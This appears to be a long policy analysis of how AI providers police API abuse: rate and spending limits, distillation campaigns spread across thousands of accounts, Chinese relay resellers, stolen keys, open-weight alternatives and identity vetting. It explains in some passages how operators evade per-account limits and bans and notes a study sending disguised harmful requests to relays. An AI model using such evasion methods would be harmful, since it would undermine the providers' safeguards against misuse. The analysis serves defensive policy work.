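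Limits on requests or tokens per minute mainly protect a company's servers from overload. On the lowest standard tier, Anthropic lets a customer send Claude Fable up to 4,000 requests and receive up to 100,000 tokens each minute. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the customer reaches the token limit at 100 answers a minute. At that rate, the customer would reach the tier's $500 monthly spending cap in under two hours, so the cap restricts anyone who wants a great many answers more than the rate limits do.

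Companies raise these limits as an account builds up a record, but they count different things.

| Company | Conditions for the highest standard tier | Monthly spending allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 in purchases | $200,000 |
| Google | $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first one | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |
| Anthropic | Usage history and good standing | $200,000 |

OpenAI used to be stricter. An older list of its tiers, quoted in the forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, required $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait for a limit of $10,000 a month. A customer can now get 20 times that limit after paying half as much, with no listed wait. Google also lowered its spending requirements and sped up upgrades in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). These changes help both growing businesses and abusers.

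A spending requirement costs an abuser little, because the money buys API use they want anyway. A waiting period is more useful against stolen cards, since it gives the cardholder time to notice the first charge and dispute it. Patient sellers can open accounts early and let them age, as sellers of Twitter accounts did, but to age an API account they would also need a payment that nobody disputes.

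OpenAI also limits how fast a large customer's traffic can grow. Above a million input tokens a minute, its rule of thumb is that traffic should grow by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. That still allows fivefold growth in an hour, so the rule does more to prevent overload than abuse.

### Why sending caps worked on hijacked computers

Internet providers used an earlier form of rate limit when they capped how much email their customers could send. Banks use **velocity checks**, which count how often a card or device appears within a short time.

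Rate limits work best when abuse looks very different from ordinary use. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, studied a day's outgoing email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Of these customers, 93.5 percent sent fewer than 60 messages, while hijacked machines at the same provider sent an average of 21,000 a day. A daily cap of 1,000 would have stopped about 95 percent of the email from an average hijacked machine, and fewer than one customer in 100 would have noticed.

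Spammers could avoid a rate limit by spreading their mail across more machines, and card thieves can avoid one by making only a purchase or two with each stolen card. Both methods bring the activity on each machine or card down to an ordinary level, so the limit no longer separates abuse from normal use.

### What 26 requests a day shows

The distillation campaigns spread their requests in the same way. The three that Anthropic reported in February involved 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account. The Alibaba campaign in the June letter involved 28.8 million exchanges across roughly 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 1,150 per account and 26 per account per day. A programmer testing an app could easily send 26 requests in an hour. A limit low enough to stop an account like this would make the API useless to most customers.

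These averages combine accounts with uneven use. Moonshot sent its 3.4 million exchanges in the February campaigns through "hundreds" of accounts, according to Anthropic, so those accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 each. The remaining accounts averaged about 570. A limit might have affected Moonshot's busiest accounts even if it never affected a typical DeepSeek or MiniMax account.

The figure of 26 a day also assumes that every account was active for all 45 days. If Anthropic banned accounts and the operators replaced them, each account was active for less time and used more heavily. An account that lasted a week, for example, would have averaged about 165 requests a day. Anthropic's later count for Alibaba suggests even heavier use. It found at least 151 million exchanges between May and July, with just over 3,500 accounts at the peak, or about 470 a day for each account. At Fable's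 list price, 470 short exchanges cost about $23, so an account would reach a $500 monthly cap in about three weeks if it stayed active that long.

Requests also vary widely in size. A request to analyse a large program can use a hundred times as many tokens as a simple question, and would count a hundred times as much towards a spending limit. The averages show that a limit on the number of requests would have missed most of these accounts, but they can't show how close the accounts came to their token or spending limits. They don't prove that the operators used so many accounts to avoid limits, either, since frequent bans would also have forced them to keep opening new ones.

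### Accounts multiplied by the limit

An operator's total capacity is the number of accounts it controls multiplied by the limit on each. If the company halves the limit, the operator needs twice as many accounts to keep the same capacity. Suppose an operator wants 28.8 million short exchanges in a month and can buy and set up any number of accounts for $5 each.

| Monthly limit per account | Accounts needed | Cost of the accounts |
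|---|---|---|
| 10,000 exchanges | 2,880 | $14,400 |
| 1,000 exchanges | 28,800 | $144,000 |
| 100 exchanges | 288,000 | $1.44 million |

At Fable's list price, the exchanges themselves would cost about $1.4 million. A limit of 1,000 exchanges a month would raise that cost by only a tenth, while a limit of 100 would double it. But 100 exchanges a month is about three a day, and few honest customers could work with so little. The price of accounts would probably rise if someone tried to buy 288,000 of them, so the estimate in the last row may be too low.

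Rate limits work much better when the company counts linked accounts together. Suppose it infers from payment details that the 28,800 accounts in the second row belong to 100 groups, and applies the 1,000-exchange limit to each group. The operator's capacity then falls from 28.8 million exchanges to 100,000. The company could ban the accounts if it were certain about the links. A shared limit is useful when the evidence is weaker, because an honest customer grouped by mistake loses some capacity but keeps the account.

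Companies already do some of this counting. Anthropic applies its limits to a whole organisation, so creating more keys doesn't raise a customer's limit. Google caps total spending on each billing account. An operator can avoid both rules by registering more organisations or using more cards, and the company then has to find links that the operator has tried to hide.

Coordinated accounts are difficult to identify. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) used conversations from a consumer chat service, in which network addresses only roughly correspond to users. People who share an address can look like one user, and one person on a VPN, which disguises the address, can look like several. The study also left out low-volume accounts, which a patient attacker would use. It recommends, as a priority, using a real provider's logs to measure how often honest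 accounts appear coordinated. Without that figure, a company can't tell how many legitimate customers a shared limit would slow down.

A single company may also see only part of the traffic. In an advisory, three US security agencies allege that Chinese companies spread requests across accounts, models and platforms, including cloud services and firms that combine several models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. If each supplier sets its own limit, an operator who uses all of them can still send as many requests as the limits allow in total.

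### Charging for each message

Companies can also discourage bulk abuse by charging for each message or by making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for it. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the second approach for email in 1992, and it is now called **proof of work**. In the best-known version, the computer tries one value after another until a formula gives a result that starts with a set number of zeros. This takes many attempts, but the receiver can check the answer with one calculation.

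Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message and might do so again if spam became harder to send. At that price, a computer would have to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. To keep it below that number, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

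The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. Spammers would buy fast computers, while other people would use the ones they had. Even with puzzles designed to reduce this advantage, a spammer's machine might be four times as fast as an ordinary sender's. A limit of 2,000 emails a day for the spammer would then limit the ordinary sender to about 500, roughly eight times the average.

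Hijacked computers would require an even stricter limit. If spammers controlled a million of them, keeping spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, about four times the average. To enforce that limit, each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes.

At the British provider, 0.62 percent of customers sent more than eight times the average in a day, and 1.56 percent sent more than four times. Of the roughly 260 million computers then on the internet, 1.56 percent is about 4 million. Measured by the hour, the scheme would have hindered more legitimate users, between 5 and 13 percent, because many people switch on a computer and send several messages at once. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring the same proof of work for every message was unworkable.

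In response, two other researchers, Camp and Liu, proposed basing the difficulty of the puzzles on the sender's reputation. They noted that a machine sending email for the first time is sending spam more than 95 percent of the time, according to CircleID. A new sender would therefore face harder puzzles than one with a good record. AI companies apply similar reasoning when they give new accounts lower limits.

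The objection about heavy legitimate users is much weaker for model APIs, which already charge for every token. Businesses that sent a lot of email would have got nothing in return for solving puzzles, but those that spend a lot on an API get useful work for their money and can stop buying when it is no longer worth the price.

An abuser with a stolen card or key makes someone else pay for tokens, much as a spammer with a botnet would solve puzzles on hijacked computers. The price may also be too low to deter abusers who do pay. A large technology company can afford $1.4 million for 28.8 million answers if the answers save it more than that in research costs.

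*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes that model APIs require users to solve computational puzzles, which get harder the more information an account appears to have extracted. Ordinary users would get easy puzzles. But since the difficulty depends only on each account's own requests, an attacker could presumably keep the puzzles easy by spreading requests across thousands of accounts.

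### Free credits and flat subscriptions

Some abusers pay much less than the metered price without stealing anything. Customers of Chinese relays pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than official prices, according to Uren. Relays can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk and split one subscription among several users. Some also sell their customers' conversations to AI developers, or secretly substitute a cheaper model.

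A free credit can make it profitable just to open accounts. If an account costs $1 to open and comes with $5 of free use, a relay gains $4 of use each time. It loses nothing if the company bans the account after the credit is spent. To prevent this, the company has to keep the credit below the cost of opening an account, or release it gradually. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says abusers exploited most often. Abusers may target such programmes because they often include free or discounted use.

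Flat subscriptions create a similar gap. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows use that would cost $2,000 at metered prices. The company can afford this if most subscribers use only $150 worth. A relay that shares the subscription among enough customers can use the whole allowance. If it charges 80 percent less than the metered price, it collects $400, twice what it paid.

The same US advisory describes Chinese AI companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. One of them, StepFun, allegedly pooled employee accounts and balanced the work among them. The agencies recommend comparing each account's usage with its payments, and looking for new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately. An enthusiastic new subscriber might also reach the limit immediately, so this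 is stronger evidence of abuse when many linked accounts do it.

Narrowing the gap between subscription and metered prices would make resale less profitable even if the company never identified a reseller. It would also make subscriptions worse value for honest heavy users, and companies compete for those customers.

### Containing a stolen key

Someone who steals an API key also gets its owner's limits and good record. A thief ran up $82,000 in charges in two days on an account that usually spent about $180 a month, according to TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. Google now caps monthly spending at $250 on its lowest paid tier, which would have prevented nearly all of that loss. But a customer who spends $180 a month will have spent more than $1,000 within six months, enough to qualify for a cap of at least $20,000.

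A thief's spending can even raise an account's limit. Tom's Hardware describes an intruder who sent requests through a Google customer's forgotten web service. The customer's account had a $2,000 cap, but once the intruder's spending took the account past $1,000, Google automatically moved it to a tier with a cap between $20,000 and $100,000. A budget alert arrived the next morning, after A$10,000 in charges, and another A$15,000 followed while the customer was talking to Google support. A bank would usually check with the customer after such a sudden increase in spending.

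A limit that the owner sets is safer because it stays in place until the owner changes it. Google's customers can set a monthly cap for each project, but the cap takes about 10 minutes to start working, and they must pay for any use in the meantime. Google also limits some accounts on its higher tiers to $200 of spending in any 10 minutes, so the delay should cost them around $200. OpenAI customers can set a hard monthly limit on a single key, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. These limits protect only customers who use them, and the customer with the forgotten web service might not have thought to set one.

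Limits also reduce what a thief can do before anyone notices. A low daily cap would have slowed the data thieves who used a stolen key to attack other organisations for three weeks. A cap near the owner's normal use would also have made the theft more obvious, because the owner's software would have started to fail.

### When a few answers are enough

Even the lowest limits have to let a new customer try the product, so they also let through someone who needs only ten answers. The bird-flu researcher's thousands of messages could also have stayed under a $500 monthly cap, since 5,000 short exchanges cost only $240 at Fable's list price. A limit might have interrupted the busy relay behind the smallpox-family application, but probably not during the single hour the application took.

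A cap on blocked requests would be more useful here than a cap on all requests. A bank card locks after a few wrong PINs, no matter how rarely it is used. A company could suspend an account in the same way after a few serious blocked requests, then have someone review it. A person who needs one dangerous answer may need many attempts to get it, and each attempt is a chance to stop them. Such a cap would do nothing against someone whose requests never trigger the filter, and it could lock out a biologist whose legitimate work often triggers the filter.

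## Where do blocked users go?

Blocked users can buy access through a relay, use a stolen key or account, or run an open-weight model. Relays and stolen keys let them return to the same model. Open-weight models are usually weaker, and in July 2026 the best were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. It is unknown how many blocked users choose each option.

### The relay trade

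*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) gives the most detailed account of relays. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so developers there buy it through a chain of small businesses. Suppliers open or acquire accounts in bulk, using phone numbers and payment cards from other suppliers. Relay operators sell access through these accounts, and resellers buy some of it wholesale to sell to individual customers. Few firms handle more than one or two of these steps.

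Customers usually pay one yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens that officially cost a dollar. According to Qian, the customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, and most just want a better model for their work. She bases this description on informal conversations, which are also part of her evidence that agents recruit real people in poorer countries to pass identity checks.

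The evidence about academic customers is firmer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the code behind papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used model APIs, 21 of which used at least one relay. The researchers, most of them at CISPA, a German centre for information security, then searched for other projects that used the same services. In total, they identified 17 relays and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some models are unavailable.

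Relays advertise openly online, as Feldman (2026) reports in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were selling access to American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. One person's count of one building can't show the size of the trade, but it suggests sellers expect little trouble from local authorities.

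Relays break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian writes that most small relays escape punishment but that the risk grows with the business, which gives operators a reason to stay small. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 relays.

### Why the trade survives bans

When an AI company bans a relay's accounts, the account suppliers still have stock and the customers still want access, so another relay can do business with both. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. Eleven of the 17 relays in the CISPA study used freely available software for managing keys and routing requests, so a new operator does not have to build its own.

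No single relay matters as much to the trade as McColo did to the botnets. Four of the 17 relays had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, and the trade continued.

Bans can still reduce a relay's profit. In the earlier example, a $200 subscription allows $2,000 of use. The table shows how much of that allowance a relay has to sell before a ban to recover the $200.

| Relay's discount | Revenue from the whole allowance | Share it must sell to break even |
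|---|---|---|
| 70% | $600 | 33% |
| 80% | $400 | 50% |
| 90% | $200 | 100% |

At a 90 percent discount, the relay loses money if its account is banned before it has sold the whole allowance. A relay that charges so little must be getting its accounts more cheaply or earning money in some other way. Some relays use accounts opened with stolen cards, which cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how common this is.

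Several Chinese developers have claimed that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers, and make their real profit by selling records of the customers' conversations. These records can be valuable for training because they show a model working through real engineering problems. Qian treats the claim that relays systematically sell them as unverified. SenseTime has bought recorded conversations, so such records do have buyers, but this doesn't show that relays depend on the income.

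Faster bans would therefore hurt the cheapest relays first. They could respond by raising prices, selling more of their customers' data or cheating on what they deliver.

### What the AI company can't see

When a request comes through a relay, the AI company sees the relay's account, payment details and network address. Many customers share each account, and one customer's requests may go through several accounts, so an account's history no longer describes one person or organisation.

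A ban also falls on the relay's account rather than on the customer whose requests caused it. The relay behind the smallpox-family grant application had more than a dozen customers. If the AI company closes one of a relay's accounts, the relay can move everyone on it to another, and the customer who caused the ban may not notice. The relay may well know who its customers are, since many pay through Chinese payment apps, but it has no reason to tell the company.

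Qian argues that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could hide in the same way as a developer avoiding a regional block. She gives no example, but the argument is sound as far as hiding identity goes. The AI company still receives the requests, though, so its filters can block them and its model can refuse.

Relays do not reliably offer a model with weaker safeguards, either. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests, disguised by four methods, to three relays and to the official services. The relays' answers were sometimes more harmful than the official ones and sometimes less. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they were less harmful under all four methods. However, the researchers were measuring how far relays differed from the official services, and a determined abuser would try more than four methods.

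### Do relays deliver what they sell?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether customers got the model they paid for. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular relays and compared these 24 products with the official versions.

The largest difference was on questions from American medical licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent correctly through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each of the three relays. Zhang and colleagues also used a test called fingerprinting, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. At all three relays, the best match was the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that the relays had not substituted a cheaper model. The researchers suspect that the relays had instead reduced or switched off the model's reasoning, which costs money to run.

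Eleven of the 24 products failed the fingerprint test. One relay sold a product as a DeepSeek reasoning model, but its answers matched those of a version that does not reason at length. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition was also 39 percentage points below the official model's. Both results suggest that the relay substituted a different model.

Other cases are less clear. Two relays sold a version of GPT-5 whose fingerprint resembled that of a small open-weight model, yet its mathematics score was only 2 to 8 points below the official version's. A model that small should have done far worse. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the relays may have sent only some requests to the smaller model. Fingerprinting was right 96 percent of the time in trials with known models, but they covered only a few kinds of substitution.

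Customers can't easily protect themselves by paying more. Among the 24 products, price did not predict how far accuracy fell, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship. Some products cost as much as the official version or more, so relays do not always compete on price. They also sell access to people who can't get it any other way.

### Whether cheating limits the market

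Fear of being cheated can hold back an illegal trade, because buyers can't take a dishonest seller to court. Someone who buys stolen card numbers may find that they don't work or that the seller has sold them to ten other people. In the extreme case, which economists call a market for lemons, buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only an average price, so honest sellers leave and average quality falls further. Zhang and colleagues see the conditions for this in the relay market, where the seller knows which model is answering and the customer sees only a name and a price.

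So far, cheating does not seem to have driven honest sellers out. One of the three relays came within 3 percentage points of the official services on average in science and mathematics, while another fell short by almost 10. Customers can also compare sellers using public lists that rank relays by price and reliability, and several websites now offer to test whether a relay is using the model it claims. Sellers of fake Twitter accounts eased buyers' distrust by replacing faulty accounts.

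Many relay customers can also tolerate some cheating. A student who pays 14 cents on the dollar may be satisfied with a weaker model that still fixes the code. Cheating is a bigger problem for a hacker who needs the strongest available model. It is also a bigger problem for a laboratory that wants to copy Claude's reasoning, because answers from a cheaper model would contaminate its training data. So cheating probably hinders abuse that needs the best models more than it reduces the number of customers.

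Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI companies offer a simple way for outsiders to verify which model is answering. Researchers who depend on relays would benefit, since a paper about GPT-5 is of little use if another model produced the answers. But it would also help every other customer find a reliable relay, which would remove one of the market's few natural weaknesses.

### Stolen keys and accounts

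In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen API keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys belonged to customers of Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The thieves had collected them from public websites, where the customers had presumably exposed them by mistake.

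Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and two months later named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that divided its work much as the relay trade does. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access at several prices, and customers used the tools to make sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented.

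A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Members began to speculate about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. One email alleged that a single service had more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have wanted to make a rival look important.

Microsoft concludes that the seizure disrupted the group and the case was a powerful deterrent. The quarrels support this, because an account ban rarely makes the people behind the account fear being identified. But Microsoft published no figures on how much stolen access people used before and after the seizure. The website was also a weak point that a looser chain of sellers might not have.

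Resellers can turn a stolen key into money quickly because they have many customers ready to use it before the owner notices. At relay discounts of 70 to 90 percent, the thief who ran up $82,000 of Gemini use could have resold it for between $8,200 and $24,600. A $250 spending cap on the account would have reduced that to between $25 and $75, so caps also make keys less worth stealing.

Thieves may soon find more keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that AI can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. AI companies and their customers can also search for exposed keys and disable them before anyone uses them.

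### Running an open-weight model

People can use an open-weight model without an account with its developer, so the developer has no account to monitor or ban. In November 2026 the UK's NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software that security teams had built to test their own defences. The agency wrote that this software had become cheap to run when "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

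The agency's statement shows that attackers use both alternatives, but not how many use each or whether they had first lost access to an official service. Some may have chosen open-weight models from the start because they were cheap or left no records with an AI company. The rise in attacks therefore does not measure displacement caused by bans.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, has measured how much capability a hacker loses by switching to an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards, according to The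 Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

A few months can make a large difference when models improve this quickly. AISI and its American counterpart tested how far Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from Moonshot, could get towards working attacks on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, while Kimi K3 scored well below them but above GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

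The gap may have grown since July. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described a further jump at the frontier. Open-weight developers will probably match it too, but it is unclear how soon.

### Do bans still matter?

If open-weight models are good enough for what abusers want to do, a ban achieves little. The security publication Lawfare describes these models as already extremely useful for organising several kinds of hacking. It cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released about two months after one leading closed model and six weeks after another. Kimi was competitive with them on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Many attackers do not need that skill. The NCSC found that the weaknesses behind the recent attacks were all familiar, and that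 good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

On the other hand, a user who loses Claude and has to settle for an open-weight model loses something of value. Abusers would have no reason to pay for closed models if the free ones were just as good. In July 2026 hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, according to an expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), because open-weight models took considerable skill and computing power to run. In the relay trade, many Chinese developers also put up with unreliable sellers and privacy risks to use Claude, even though they can easily get the best open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese companies.

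Lack of skill may be becoming less of an obstacle. The software that the NCSC described in November does much of the work of organising an attack, so its users need less expertise than hackers did in July. Computing power is still an obstacle to running a large model privately. Someone without the hardware can rent the model from a hosting company, but would again have an account that the company could monitor.

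How much a ban achieves therefore depends on the task. A scammer who wants friendly messages in good English can get them from almost any recent model, so losing access to the best one hardly matters. But if the gap stays at four to seven months, a hacker looking for new vulnerabilities who is kept off every closed model has to wait about that long for an open-weight model with today's best abilities. Software makers can use those months to find and fix the same flaws. The delay is shorter for anyone who can find a trustworthy relay or another AI company with weaker controls.

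Distillation may also shorten the delay. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, have all released leading open-weight models, and Anthropic accuses all three of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. If those answers improved their models, bulk abuse that Anthropic failed to stop has made the alternatives to Claude more useful to hackers. How much the answers helped is disputed.

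Uren expects the relay market to adapt to any restriction that doesn't cut off everybody, because there is too much money in it. American controls have become stricter since he made that prediction in July. By November, the US government and American AI companies were acting against methods Chinese developers had long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If open-weight models now fall further behind the best closed models, abusers will lose more when they are banned from the closed ones. But new chip limits arrived at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from policing accounts.

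## What does checking customers' identity add?

Identity checks make bulk abuse more expensive, because an operator who wants a thousand accounts may need a thousand people or sets of documents. They do much less against someone who needs one account and can pay a stranger to complete the check. Banks have long dealt with the same problem, because the law requires them to know who their customers are.

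### How a bank gets to know a customer

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards behind most countries' laws against money laundering. Suppose a furniture importer wants a bank account. The bank first collects the company's registered name, address and registration number and checks them against official records. It also checks the identity document of the person opening the account.

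The bank then looks for the **beneficial owners**, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Many countries count anyone who holds more than 25 percent. If a foreign holding company owns the furniture company, and one woman owns 60 percent of the holding company, the bank has to identify her even if her name isn't on the application.

Next, the bank asks what the account is for. If the company expects to pay suppliers in Vietnam about £50,000 a month, the bank can compare payments with that figure for as long as the account is open. If £2 million arrives from forty strangers and leaves the same day, software raises an alert and an employee investigates. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, they report the activity to a national agency, and the bank must not tell the customer.

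Banks check politicians and companies whose owners are hard to identify more thoroughly than they check pensioners with savings accounts.

### What the banks' checks achieved

Many countries have KYC laws that work poorly in practice. Of the 120 jurisdictions covered in FATF's 2022 report on how well countries meet its standards, about half had adequate laws for identifying the owners of companies, but only about one in ten applied them effectively.

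In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested identity checks by posing as consultants who wanted to set up an untraceable company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. A bank may later be unable to identify the owner of a company set up this way.

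Europol, the EU's police agency, also found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that investigators followed up only about 10 percent of the reports sent to authorities, and that European authorities confiscated only about 1 percent of criminal proceeds. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the whole system reduces criminals' finances by less than 0.1 percent and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. That estimate probably understates the benefit because it leaves out crimes prevented by denying criminals an account, which nobody has measured well.

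In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 11 American banks and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1 percent at the largest. The GAO also found that investigators in many agencies use the reports banks file under these rules, so the amount of money confiscated doesn't capture the reports' full value.

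Criminals get around the checks in two main ways. They recruit money mules, people who open an account or lend an existing one for a fee. A mule's documents are genuine, so the bank can usually detect the arrangement only from later payments. Criminals also create **synthetic identities**, which combine real details, such as a child's Social Security number, with a false name and date of birth. The child is unlikely to notice for years, so this fraud can last longer than the theft of an adult's identity.

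### Ownership rules and photo checks at AI companies

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled from countries where it does not sell, even if they operate elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any firm more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries. Chinese groups had been using Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these groups to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude for distillation.

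A firm with a 49 percent Chinese shareholder would pass the numerical test, but Anthropic could still exclude it if that shareholder controlled it in some other way. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the standard check requires an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and photo identification from its representative. These don't show who owns or controls the organisation, so Anthropic has to look elsewhere, and FATF's findings suggest that many countries' ownership records are poor.

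Since April 2026, Anthropic has also asked some individual users to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, runs the checks. In June, a spokesperson said Anthropic was asking only a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

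Eligibility for Claude depends on where a person lives and who owns a company, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports. A passport shows nationality, so it proves neither. Some people with Russian and Chinese passports have reported losing their accounts after an identity check, though Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the cause. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many users it had checked or how many accounts it had then closed.

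OpenAI announced identity checks for API customers a year earlier than Anthropic. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the company planned to limit some future models to organisations verified with a government-issued ID. One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models*, so one person could verify about four a year.

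The current rule allows each person only one account or organisation. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* also describes a business check, which can involve company documents, tax records and a statement of how the organisation will use the models. That statement could help account-level monitoring in the same way as a bank's question about expected activity. If a company says it runs a recipe app, a thousand requests about network intrusion are much more suspicious. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have.

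In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. The proposal covered rented computers, so it would have affected people who run open-weight models on rented hardware more than customers of a model API. The department had not finalised it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on. OpenAI and Anthropic introduced their own checks without such a law.

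### Vetting for dangerous capabilities

AI companies also use identity checks to decide who can use their models' most dangerous capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help with hacking and biology. Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the safeguards made little difference on that kind of work. They were a much bigger obstacle for some professionals, because Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

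Security professionals can apply for three levels of access under rules that Anthropic last revised in October 2026.

| Access level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
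| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks for much more than a passport at the higher levels. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a recent test report, contract or client reference. A criminal could fake such a firm, but that would take far longer than buying an account, and a second attempt would need a different firm. For Specialized access, the US government takes part in every review.

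The programme's terms also make it hard to run a relay within the rules. A customer needs separate approval to serve its own clients, and even then the clients may not send requests to the model themselves. Anthropic keeps records of most participants' traffic, so it can compare what they do with what they said they would do.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has a similar structure. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, while Daybreak Red is for organisations. OpenAI's newest specialised hacking model requires further approval. OpenAI forbids participants from reselling or forwarding their access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution. The institution must name someone to watch for misuse by its staff and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

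Vetted accounts are valuable to thieves, so both companies also control how users log in. Anthropic requires participants at the lowest level to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will not accept long-lived keys at that level. Individuals in OpenAI's programme need a physical security key, whose secret OpenAI says nobody can copy. This stops a thief who has only the password, but someone who took the identity check for another person can still hand them the key.

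Vetting can also fail on the company's side. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the individual accounts affected. OpenAI has not published how many accounts there were or whether anyone misused them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed about how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's first Mythos model, while OpenAI was opening its tools to a wider group of verified users. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations. A small group is easier to supervise, but it leaves out many of the people who defend ordinary companies.

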